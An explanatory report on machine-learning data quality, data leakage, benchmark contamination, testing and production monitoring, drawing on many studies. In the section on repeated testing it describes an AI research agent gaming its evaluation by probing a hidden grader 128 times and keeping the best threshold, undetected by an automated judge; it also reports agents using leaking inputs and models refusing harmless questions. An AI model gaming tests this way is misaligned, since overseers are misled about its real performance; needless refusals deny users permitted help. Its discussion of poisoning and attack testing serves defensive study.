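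The difference comes from the share of records that are wrong. Suppose a detector finds 90% of wrong records and falsely flags 4.5% of correct ones. If 15% of 10,000 records are wrong, it flags 1,350 wrong records and about 380 correct ones. If only 1% are wrong, it flags 90 wrong records and about 450 correct ones, so about five out of six flagged records would be deleted by mistake.

Records removed by mistake tend to be informative ones. In the image experiments of *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026), difficult but correct examples made up 53% of the wrongly removed images when 5% of the data were corrupt and 74% when 10% were, but only 12% when 20% were. These figures depend on the cutoff for "difficult".

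Suspect records can also be given less weight instead of being deleted. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) compared several ways to treat suspect records in data used for mapping crops. Dropping every flagged record worked worst on average, while removing only the most suspect records or giving doubtful ones less weight worked best. In the materials study, giving suspect records less weight worked almost as well as full cleaning, without deleting any.

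### Errors in labels

A label is the answer a model learns to give, so a model trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of labelling error in automated driving, including wrong categories, badly drawn boxes around objects and missing edge cases. Several of these errors arise before anyone labels an image, for example when the instructions are ambiguous or the annotators do not know what the labels are for.

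Labelling by hand is slow, so teams increasingly let a language model produce the first labels. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) describes a case on Brasil Participativo, a government platform where citizens propose policies. The team needed to sort proposals into 36 subject categories but lacked expert annotators. In April 2025, a small language model running on a local computer labelled 10,186 proposals in about 95 minutes. The team used these labels for roughly six months before auditing them.

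For the audit, three experts independently labelled 200 proposals without seeing the language model's answers. At least two experts agreed on 159 proposals, and the model's label matched the majority on only 50% of these. Random guessing among 36 categories would match far less often, so the labels had some value. A larger model might do better.

The experts' own standard was uncertain, and they reached no majority on 41 proposals. Two experts agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.81), but the third agreed with them much less (0.34 and 0.32). This suggests that the third expert read the categories differently, and more labelling would not fix that unless the team first settled the definitions.

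The language model had labelled the 2,036 test records as well as the training records. The team's best configuration later reached 67% accuracy on a test file of 2,000 proposals. If the language model also labelled those proposals, as seems likely, the score measures how often the classifier matched the language model's labels, not how often the classifier was correct.

Errors in test labels can also hide the benefit of cleaning. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps. Removing the suspect apps from the training data never raised the AUC above its original 0.79. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The lack of improvement was partly because the detectors also flagged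 difficult but useful apps, and partly because the test labels still contained errors, so a model's correct predictions could be counted as wrong.

### A search for the most damaging errors

Tests of cleaning methods often add errors at random, although real errors cluster. Zhu and colleagues built SAVAGE, a tool that searches for the realistic pattern of errors that harms a system most. It covers missing values, wrong labels and selection bias, in which some kinds of record are missing from the dataset. The user chooses the type of error and limits the share of records it may affect.

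The search has two levels. The upper level uses beam search to choose the columns that determine which records to corrupt. It tries each column alone, keeps the most damaging choices, adds a second column to each, and continues until adding a column no longer increases the damage or it reaches a set limit. For each choice of columns, the lower level tunes the exact ranges and the probability of an error using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. In every trial, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline, including cleaning, and scores the resulting model on separate test data.

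The researchers used seven datasets, ranging from 442 rows to 3.2 million, that covered income, staff resignations, credit-card defaults, police frisks, loan approvals and diabetes. They tested eight cleaning methods, from filling in missing values with the average to automated systems that choose the cleaning steps.

Missing values in fewer than 10% of a single column's rows lowered the AUC of most methods by more than 0.05. At 30%, the loss exceeded 0.15 in most cases. Wrong labels and selection bias did more harm. On the income data, every method's AUC fell below 0.6 when either error affected 15% of records. On the resignation data, every method's AUC fell below 0.45, which is worse than guessing, when either error affected 25% of records.

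For a diabetes dataset from India, SAVAGE selected an error pattern that blanked out values for people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With errors in 10% of records, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds, fell from 0.95 to 0.81. With errors in 30%, it fell to 0.36, compared with 0.87 under error patterns that other researchers had designed by hand for an earlier benchmark. The hand-designed patterns did not let missing values depend on the diagnosis. In practice, missing values can easily depend on the outcome being predicted, as when a pump sensor fails just before the pump does.

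SAVAGE shows how bad plausible errors could be, but not how often they occur, because Zhu and colleagues inserted every error themselves. Their search also used the test scores to find the worst pattern, and their models were fairly simple, the largest being a neural network with one layer of ten neurons. Still, in one comparison on the income data, random gaps in half of the records left the AUC at 0.85, while gaps chosen by the search in a tenth of them cut it to 0.58. A team that tests its cleaning only with random gaps could therefore be far too confident in it.

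### Why cleaning can miss poisoning

Ordinary cleaning looks for records that break a rule or look unlike the others, but an attacker can add false records that do neither. Suppose the repair contractor adds 100 false breakdown records to the pump data, with vibration readings copied from healthy pumps. Each has the right format, a plausible value and a permitted label. The outlier filter from the earlier example would on average delete fewer than one of them, but 84 of the 100 genuine breakdown records. The harm comes from many false records together, so checking records one at a time cannot detect it.

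Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with two published poisoning methods, which alter values in the training data, and note that poisoning attacks typically aim to evade detection. With 10% of records affected, the poisoning methods lowered a simple model's AUC to 0.83 and 0.79, while SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58. An insider might therefore do more damage by blanking out well-chosen fields than by using a specialised attack, and the result would look like ordinary missing data. This comparison covers one dataset, and few attackers could change a tenth of a company's records. The attacker would also need a pipeline similar to the company's to search for damaging patterns. However, a small sample of the data may be enough for the search, since patterns that SAVAGE found on 1% of the loan data did similar damage when applied to the full dataset.

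To find such records, a company needs evidence from outside the dataset. The water company could compare each reported breakdown with invoices for spare parts, or check whether one contractor reports far more breakdowns than others who service the same kind of pump. Both checks require knowing who supplied each record, and companies often lack this provenance information.

### What common checks catch

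A schema check compares columns, data types and formats with a written specification. A range check flags values outside set limits. In a label audit, people relabel a sample and compare the new labels with the existing ones.

| Error | Schema check | Range check | Label audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column, or text in a number field | Catches it | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
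| −99 in place of a missing value | Usually misses it | Catches it if −99 is outside the limits | Usually misses it |
| Wrong unit | Usually misses it | Catches it if the numbers become implausible | Usually misses it |
| Wrong but plausible value | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Wrong label from the permitted list | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the sample includes it |
| Whole group of records absent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
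| Poisoned record with valid values | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the sample includes it and the label looks wrong |

Range checks can also flag rare but correct values, so a flag should lead to a review, not automatic deletion. They are more useful for spotting sudden changes in a whole column. A lead data scientist told McCormack and colleagues that quality thresholds on incoming data revealed mistakes sooner than the model's performance figures, which took time to change. The thresholds also showed immediately where the problem had started. None of these checks would detect that a whole group of records is missing, so the company also needs an independent count, such as a list of all its pumps.

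A larger label audit is more likely to find errors. If 100 of 10,000 records have false labels, a random sample of 200 will include at least one of them 87% of the time. If only 20 are false, the chance falls to 33%, and the auditor still has to recognise the error. Random samples are especially likely to miss errors in rare categories. In the Brazilian training data, the three smallest categories had 23 examples in total and the largest had 1,642, so the team drew its audit sample by category.

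## Why do models pass their tests and then fail?

To estimate how well a model will do in use, a team sets aside part of its cleaned and labelled data, trains the model on the rest, and measures how often it is right on the part set aside. This score can be far too high if test data leaked into training, or if the test cases are easier or more uniform than real ones. Even an accurate score can mislead, because an average does not show whether the errors are scattered or fall on the same inputs every time.

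### How leakage inflates a score

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, the case study at a car manufacturer, draws on interviews with ten people. Two designed systems, six handled data or built and tested models, and two verified finished functions. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

All six interviewees in implementation had encountered data leakage, either at work or in personal and academic projects. Nobody in design or verification recalled a case. Leaks may rarely reach verification, or verification engineers may not recognise them, but it is unclear from the interviews which is true. People in all three roles defined leakage similarly, as having the same or very similar data in training and evaluation. But the designers and verifiers mostly worried about whether the data covered enough driving situations, and one designer did not consider leakage at all because designing the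 system architecture did not require it.

Data usually leaked between the training and validation sets because they were split at random. One engineer pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation, and four others gave similar accounts. A camera in a moving car takes many pictures of the same scene, so a random split puts nearly identical images in both sets. A verification engineer blamed constant re-splitting, which leaves no valid test set. One person had leaked data on purpose in a pilot study with too few images, but that model was never used outside the pilot.

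Suppose 60% of the test images nearly duplicate training images. The model is right on 99% of those and on 80% of the new ones:

reported accuracy = 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 80% = 91.4%

The model is wrong 20% of the time on new roads, more than twice its 8.6% error rate on the test. Leakage can also make a team pick the wrong model. A second model that scores 95% on the near-duplicates and 84% on new images would be the better one to put in a car, but the team would reject it because its overall score would be 90.6%, below the first model's 91.4%.

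Interviewees typically became suspicious when a score looked too good to be true. One noticed unexpectedly high performance on kinds of scenes the team had little data for. This warning sign reveals only large data leaks, because small ones don't raise the score enough to look suspicious.

To prevent leakage, interviewees proposed splitting images by time and place, so that all images from one drive go into either the training set or the test set. This requires good records of where and when the car took each picture. Splitting by place also does little for a camera that films the driver, since the same person can drive in two cities and appear in both sets.

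They also proposed similarity checks. A pre-trained model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and software measures the distance between the lists. Images that are close together form a group, and the whole group goes to one side of the split. Somebody has to decide how close images must be to count as a group. One engineer had found recordings of drives through the same location in different directions, and their images did not look alike. A similarity check would probably miss these, but GPS data would catch them.

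Most people in implementation also wanted a fixed evaluation set, and one wanted its data to come from completely different locations. The study did not test any of these measures. It found that prevention depended mostly on individual experience.

Interviewees who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in feasibility or pilot work, long before production. However, three of the study's five authors work for Volvo Cars, and any interviewees who were their colleagues may have been reluctant to describe a leak that reached customers. Other companies have caught leaks later. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 ML engineers from different companies. Four brought up leakage, which teams typically discovered only after the model had gone live and made several wrong predictions.

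### Leaks from the future and from repeated testing

The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed used "data leakage" for a slightly different mistake, training a model on information that will not exist when it has to make a prediction. At the water company, the maintenance database might have a column for repair costs, which clerks fill in after a breakdown. A model that reads this column will identify past breakdowns almost perfectly. But in live use, the column is still empty for every pump that is about to fail.

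AI agents that build models can make this mistake without anyone reviewing their choices. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models to predict deaths in hospital. Some available inputs, such as the length of the stay, only become known after the prediction is made. Without a rule about timing, agents based on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used such inputs in all ten runs. When told to use only what is known at admission, neither did so in any of ten runs. A chat session with Claude Fable 5.1 used none of them with or without the rule. Instructions had worked less well in August 2026, when an older DeepSeek model broke the rule in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four.

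The choice of measure can hide this kind of leak. Bao and colleagues found that the leaking inputs barely changed the AUC but had a much larger effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds rare cases without many false alarms. In a simple model of simulated hospital data, this score was 0.45 with the leaking inputs and 0.27 without them.

Their remedy is a program that traces each input to its source columns and rejects the input if any of those columns was unavailable at the time of prediction or if nobody has declared a source. It caught leaking inputs with disguised names that a name-based filter missed. Bao and colleagues describe LeakBench as a testbed because independent clinical experts have not yet validated its rules.

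A test set can also leak through its scores. If a team tries many versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best, it has used the test to choose the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an AI agent building detectors for network attacks wrote a script that sent candidate alarm thresholds to the official grader, read back the hidden-test accuracy and kept the best threshold. The log recorded 128 calls to the grader, but an automated judge still marked the result as valid.

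Picking the model with the best test score can produce a sizeable gain by chance alone. Suppose 128 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, make their errors independently and take a test of 1,000 questions. The best of them will score about 83%. Versions of one model make similar errors, so the gain is usually smaller, but it still disappears when the model is put to use.

### Do AI reviewers notice leakage?

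Human reviewers miss a lot of leakage. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors across 30 scientific fields. The count doesn't cover industry, where outsiders seldom see the code.

Early AI assistants were poor at catching these errors. In *Navigating Pitfalls*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) gave four of them 20 short programs, each with one common ML mistake. The assistants, which used models from 2023 and 2024 (CodeQwen1.5, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4 through GitHub Copilot), found between 30% and 50% of the mistakes. On mistakes in data preparation, most of which cause leakage, Copilot found 33% and the best of the other three found 14%. None of the four ever detected when a program tested a pre-trained model on a well-known public dataset that the model had probably trained on. Kumar and colleagues had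 used Google's Gemini to write the programs, and most contained the intended mistake even though the prompts hadn't asked for one.

Newer models do better, but the evidence on leakage itself is thin. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues took experiment plans from published ML papers and added one flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Only 2.8% of the flaws were leakage. Models had to pick the sounder of the two versions and got credit only if they chose correctly in both orders. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. That score may understate its ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that other models found easy, and human reviewers judged about 14% of the pairs ambiguous or invalid.

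A reviewer in a company usually sees a single plan, without a sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 rated each plan separately, it scored the sound one higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One model defended a plan that leaked information, arguing that the plan disclosed the leak.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) tested several models on a paper about gesture recognition for rescue drones, and all of them identified that the paper's training and test data were not independent. The result is encouraging, but a test on one flawed paper cannot show how often the models would miss this flaw or report it where it doesn't exist.

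### When test questions reach the training data

A company that adapts a pre-trained model often does not know what the supplier trained it on, so it cannot check that data for overlap with its own test. If the test is a public benchmark, its questions and answers may have been on the web when the supplier collected its data. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and without the training data they have to infer it from the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence on certain questions. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination in models that write code, notes that such methods often struggle to tell contamination from real generalisation.

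SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can lose its value. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a reported issue in one of 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare models' programming ability. Because the projects are public, the programmers' own solutions are public too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed".

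Besides contamination, the benchmark had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that the tests rejected working solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model can write a correct fix for such a task and still fail, while a model that saw the original fix in training can reproduce it and pass. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but it was hard to tell how much of that rise, or of the remaining gap to 100%, reflected programming ability.

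A model with web access can look up a benchmark's answers during the test, so keeping the benchmark out of the training data is not enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that this can inflate agents' scores even on a benchmark that was clean when it was built. A company choosing between models is therefore better off testing them on recent, unpublished questions from its own work, with web access switched off unless the finished product will have it.

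### Tests that do not resemble use

A test without leakage still covers only the cases that somebody put in it. Suppose a carmaker tests a model on 1,000 images, of which 20 show snow. The model is right on 97% of the images without snow and on none of the snowy ones, so it scores about 95%. In a northern winter, when 40% of the camera's images show snow, its accuracy drops to about 58%.

Shankar and colleagues recruited their engineers in 2021 and 2022, so the interviews are now dated. The engineers worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial services. One who worked in cloud computing said that nobody has a good idea of how a model will behave until it is in production, and the paper takes its title from that remark.

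Ten of the engineers described releasing models in stages. A new model first ran on test machines, then served a small group of customers, and reached everyone only if it did well. Engineers reviewed the results by hand before each step. Many judged the model by a business measure, such as whether more people subscribed, as well as by accuracy.

A staged release tests a model on real inputs, but only for a limited time and with a limited number of people. If a failure affects one request in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it. Teams also need to find out quickly whether predictions were right, but one engineer in finance had to wait at least two weeks. The first customers also bear the risk of failure, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but hardly for a braking system. Teams need monitoring after release to catch problems that appear later.

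Ten engineers also said they kept changing their validation data. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week, and analysts then collected similar examples for future tests. Another engineer grouped errors and built a separate validation set for each group on which the model did badly.

A team can keep a growing set of past failures alongside the untouched evaluation set that the carmaker wanted. The untouched set allows a fair comparison between this year's model and last year's. The growing set shows whether old failures have come back, but its scores are not comparable from month to month because the questions change. If engineers also train on the collected failures, they need to keep near-copies out of the test, or they create the leak that the carmaker's interviewees described.

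### What stress tests and attack tests add

In a stress test, the team makes the inputs harder, for instance by darkening images, adding noise or cutting off a sensor, or it stages rare situations. One of Shankar's interviewees described a sandbox, a closed copy of a customer-service chatbot, where staff posed as customers and said offensive things to see whether the chatbot would swear back. Based on the results, they wrote filters to block certain replies. Engineers also created artificial data that imitated failures seen in live use. Stress tests can reveal a weakness before customers encounter it, but only if someone thinks to test the conditions that expose it.

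In an attack test, the tester searches for the inputs that do the most damage. The tester changes an input, observes the result and uses it to choose the next change, as a real attacker would. This can do much more damage than random changes, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared random gaps in data with gaps chosen by a search.

Many teams save effort by running a fixed list of known attacks against each new version. The list is useful for checking that old vulnerabilities are still fixed, but a model that passes may still be easy to attack. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts of a certain kind succeeds. A list of 200 random attempts has an 82% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

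A fixed list of attacks also becomes less informative once developers know it. They may train the model on the listed attacks or write a filter for each, which raises the score to 100% even if the model still fails against reworded versions. The scanners that Kellas and colleagues got past with malicious model files had the same weakness. A successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a clean result covers only the attacks the testers tried and the effort they put in, so a useful report states both. Testing is also more useful when some testers are free to invent new attacks against the finished system, including its filters.

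### What an average score hides

A model that is right 95% of the time might fail on the same 5% of questions every time, or it might occasionally fail on any question. In the first case, engineers can find the difficult questions and send them to a person. In the second, a check that passed yesterday may fail today. Language models are prone to the second problem because their choice of words is usually partly random.

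In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a first version and three variants that require the same skill. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without web search or other tools.

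Each question's score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from its six would all be right. This is the number of ways to choose four right answers divided by the 15 ways to choose any four. The score is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, which is the chance of getting 16 right answers out of 16. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its average accuracy is 96%, but the family's score is only 33%.

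| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when all 16 answers have to be right. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for about four points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly over all questions, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because nearly all its errors were on the same few questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

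Small changes to a question greatly affected whether models answered it correctly. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family of four questions, they were usually all on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together drew only 11 wrong answers. A tester who had written only one of those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

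About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Letting the models reason longer helped less with these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images.

These results do not show how often the models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Four people tried the first question of each family, and 91% of their answers were right. They did not answer the variants or repeat the test, so the models' consistency cannot be compared with theirs.

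An ordinary pump model always gives the same answer for the same readings, so repeating its test adds nothing, but testing variations of those readings is still worthwhile. The water company's engineers could shift each reading by less than the sensor's margin of error, or start each hourly average ten minutes later, and count how many pumps' predictions change from "safe" to "about to fail".

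## What goes wrong after deployment?

Once a model is live, engineers usually can't compare each prediction with a known answer as they can in testing, and a wrong prediction has the same format as a right one. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about the problems they face at this stage, recruiting them through LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 85 people who consented, 33 completed the survey, and the researchers kept the 30 who had relevant experience. Most of these were software engineers, data scientists or researchers, though three had never put an ML system into production.

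Each participant chose five problems from a list of 16. Nineteen chose silent failure, 17 chose out-of-distribution data, 17 chose a lack of transparency and nine chose adversarial attacks. If participants had chosen at random, each problem would have received about nine votes, so silent failure received about twice as many as expected by chance, and adversarial attacks received no more than expected. The list also combined out-of-distribution data (such as data from a new make of pump) and training-serving skew (such as a mismatched averaging script) in one entry, although the two need different repairs.

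Nineteen participants learned of faults through user feedback, 16 through monitoring tools and seven through system crashes (they could give several answers). User feedback works only if the user can recognise a mistake. The water company's planner learns of a false alarm when a crew opens a healthy pump, but of a missed failure only when the pump stops.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) give detailed accounts of such failures in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. A practitioner at one retailer said that "our colleagues are our monitoring tool". At the same company, a filter discarded a quarter of the data for a few months before the team noticed.

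### Turning silent failures into errors

Abdelkader and colleagues propose ML-On-Rails, a software layer around the model. It checks whether each input has the right format and quality, is unlike the training data, or shows signs of an attack. It then returns an explanation of the prediction and a status code like those web servers use, such as 200 for success and 500 for a problem. Other software can react to the code, for example by sending the case to a person. The layer helps only with failures that one of its checks detects.

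Thirteen of the 30 participants agreed that input validation was essential and 17 strongly disagreed, perhaps because some work with data that another team has already checked. After seeing an example of ML-On-Rails, 21 agreed that its input validation was effective. A person can consider a check effective without considering it essential, so these answers don't necessarily show that the example changed people's minds, as Abdelkader and colleagues think it did. Support for error codes fell from 24 participants to 15 between the same two sets of questions.

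The researchers evaluated their own protocol by showing participants an illustrated example. The answers show that participants liked the design, but not whether it catches faults in use. Some of the participants' objections were more informative than the ratings. Several found the error messages too general to act on. Others warned that telling a sender "this input looks like an attack" would help an attacker get round the defence. The researchers replied that these alerts are for engineers, not end users. One participant worried about the work of setting up the protocol for every model.

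### How monitoring works

Naveed and colleagues divide production monitoring into six stages in their review: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the water company, engineers first define what normal looks like, such as the vibration readings in the training data, and how large a change should raise an alert. Software then records live readings and predictions, compares them with the baseline, and sends a message if the difference crosses the threshold. An engineer analyses the cause, and somebody responds by fixing a sensor, restoring an old model or training a new one. Software commonly handles detection and notification, but people still do much of the setup and nearly all of the investigation.

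Six of the seven focus groups tracked the model's predictions. These are easy to collect, and they change when something goes wrong almost anywhere upstream. One team expected the share of positive predictions to stay around 5% and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that either the population or the model had changed, though the share alone doesn't show which. The share also stays the same when errors cancel out, for example if the pump model starts flagging 50 healthy pumps and overlooking 50 failing ones.

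A correct prediction can still lead to a wrong action, because companies often apply business rules to predictions before acting on them. A participant at a bank estimated that it had about a hundred times as many rules as models. If someone raises the risk score at which the water company sends out a crew, the software still runs normally and the model stays as accurate, but failing pumps go unrepaired. Participants in four of the focus groups therefore also tracked the actions that followed from predictions.

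### What a drift score measures

To measure drift, engineers often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort the baseline values into bins, such as low and high vibration, and compare each bin's share of the baseline with its share of recent data. If *e* is the expected share and *a* the actual one, the index is a sum over all bins:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

Suppose 80% of readings were low and 20% high during training, but 60% are low and 40% high after deployment. The low bin contributes (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.058, and the high bin contributes (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.139. The index is about 0.196.

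A value of 0.196 is a minor change by two rules of thumb, even though the share of pumps with high vibration has doubled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule, in which values below 0.1 mean no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more mean a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

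Fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. Suppose the engineers take one reading from each of 100 pumps and compare them with a much larger training set, using ten bins that each hold a tenth of the training data. Chance alone will push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 1,000 pumps, that would almost never happen.

Rare values can also distort the index. A bin that grows from 0.1% of readings to 3% adds nearly 0.1 to the index by itself, and a bin with readings in only one of the two samples makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can trigger a false alarm, and proposes standard errors so that engineers can test whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. This helps with small samples, but with millions of readings even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, so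 someone still has to decide how much change matters.

The index has a more basic limitation that better statistics cannot remove. It compares only inputs, so it stays at zero if the inputs are unchanged but their relation to the outcome changes, which is called concept drift. Suppose the water company switches to a cheaper bearing that can fail without much vibration. Of 1,000 pumps, 800 still have low readings and 200 high ones, so the PSI is zero. But the share of low-reading pumps that fail within two weeks rises from 1% to 5%, so a model that flags only high readings misses 40 failing pumps instead of eight. Naveed and colleagues found monitoring for concept drift in only two of the 94 sources they reviewed.

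### Why confidence is a poor warning

PSI describes a whole batch of inputs. To judge a single input, engineers can look at how confident the model is. Suppose another model at the water company sorts pumps into "healthy", "worn bearing" and "blocked inlet". It calculates a raw number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of them is the maximum softmax probability:

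maximum softmax probability = exp(largest raw output) ÷ sum of exp(each raw output)

ML-On-Rails treats an input as out-of-distribution if this number falls below a threshold. The method assumes that a model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which is often but not reliably true. If the raw outputs are 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the highest probability is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept the input whether the readings came from a familiar pump or from a make the model had never encountered.

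Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the model knows, with no option for "none of these." In many neural networks, extreme inputs produce larger raw outputs, so confidence can rise as an input gets more unusual. For example, doubling raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the highest probability from 0.936 to 0.997.

Some survey participants preferred to combine several detection methods. Abdelkader and colleagues also suggest comparing an input directly with the training data before the model processes it, but users of pre-trained models often lack those data.

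### Late and missing outcomes

The direct way to check a live model is to compare its predictions with what happened. The pump model predicts failures within two weeks, so the engineers must wait two weeks to find out whether tonight's list was right. If the model gets worse today, it will produce 14 more lists before the first full result arrives.

Some predictions can't be checked because people acted on them. If the model flags 20 pumps and crews replace the bearings in all 20, none of those pumps breaks down. That would also happen if the model had picked 20 healthy pumps at random. A hospital has the same problem when treatment prevents the outcome that its model predicted.

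Two of the focus groups dealt with this by deliberately not acting on a small share of predictions, which one practitioner called "control traffic". The outcomes in these cases show what happens without intervention, and therefore how good the predictions are. In two other groups, regulation or the risk of losses ruled the method out. Withholding recommendations from a few online shoppers does little harm, but a suspect pump that is left to fail could cut off a street's water. The water company could instead inspect the bearings that crews remove, which would at least reveal its false alarms.

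Other teams rely on proxies, such as drift scores or customer complaints. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking these against real outcomes when they arrive, and including some cases that raised no alert. Without those cases, a team learns how many of its alerts were false but not how many failures it missed.

### False alarms and the search for a cause

A company that monitors many quantities gets false alarms even if each monitor is good. Suppose the water company runs 200 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. That produces on average two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If one real fault occurs each month and the checks catch them all, fewer than 2% of the alerts are real, and engineers soon learn to ignore them.

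One focus group reduced false alarms by treating a rise in missing values as important only if the predictions shifted at the same time. If the two signals are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, 200 such pairs checked daily would raise about seven false alarms a year instead of 730. But the team will miss faults that affect only one of the signals, such as a gap in the data that leaves the overall mix of predictions unchanged.

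False alarms also came up in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, the survey of 91 practitioners. About a third of respondents described what made monitoring hard. Of their answers, 40% concerned extra work and cost (including false alarms), 31% concerned setting up monitors (including choosing thresholds), and only 8% concerned poor data or missing outcomes. Missing outcomes may have come up less often because, unlike false alarms, they don't interrupt anyone's work.

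An alert that reflects a real fault still doesn't identify its cause. In the survey, 16% of respondents said they typically found and fixed a problem within a day, but 40% needed three days or more. Finding the cause is the most frequently reported challenge in the review by Naveed and colleagues, appearing in 31 sources.

One focus group described spending "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing an increase in false positives to a changed setting that controlled how source data entered the system. The effects had passed through several stages of the pipeline before anyone noticed them. Like most of the groups, the team had no diagram of how the data flowed, so it had to follow the data backwards by hand. A team at a bank that had such a diagram could see where the number of records dropped, and quickly identified the filter responsible.

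Comparing groups of customers can also help diagnose a shift in predictions. In one case, predictions had shifted for every group, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. A holiday or a sales campaign would more likely have affected only some groups, so the team suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

Many companies already keep versions of their code, settings and data formats, which would shorten these searches, but nobody connects these records to the alerts. A practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the team tracked configuration versions but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the predictions. Listing every recorded change from the previous 48 hours in each alert would be an easy improvement, though it would miss changes at an outside supplier.

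### When rollback and retraining help

In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, Bayram and Ahmed (2024) distinguish robustness, the ability to resist a failure, from resilience, the ability to recover from one. Teams recover mainly by rolling back to an earlier version of the system or retraining the model on newer data.

Rollback is quick, but it works only if the new version caused the problem and the team saved everything the old version needs. Suppose the water company changed its averaging script and its model at the same time. If the engineers restore only the model, they will create training-serving skew, because the old model learned from hourly averages and will now receive one-minute averages. They need to restore the model, script and settings together.

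Abdelkader and colleagues asked what a team should do when the environment changes and a model starts to behave abnormally. Most participants (21 of 30) chose retraining, followed by alerts (17), more monitoring and log analysis (16) and replacing the model (10). One participant wrote in "revert the change if possible". Reverting was not a listed answer, so the survey does not show how many would have chosen it.

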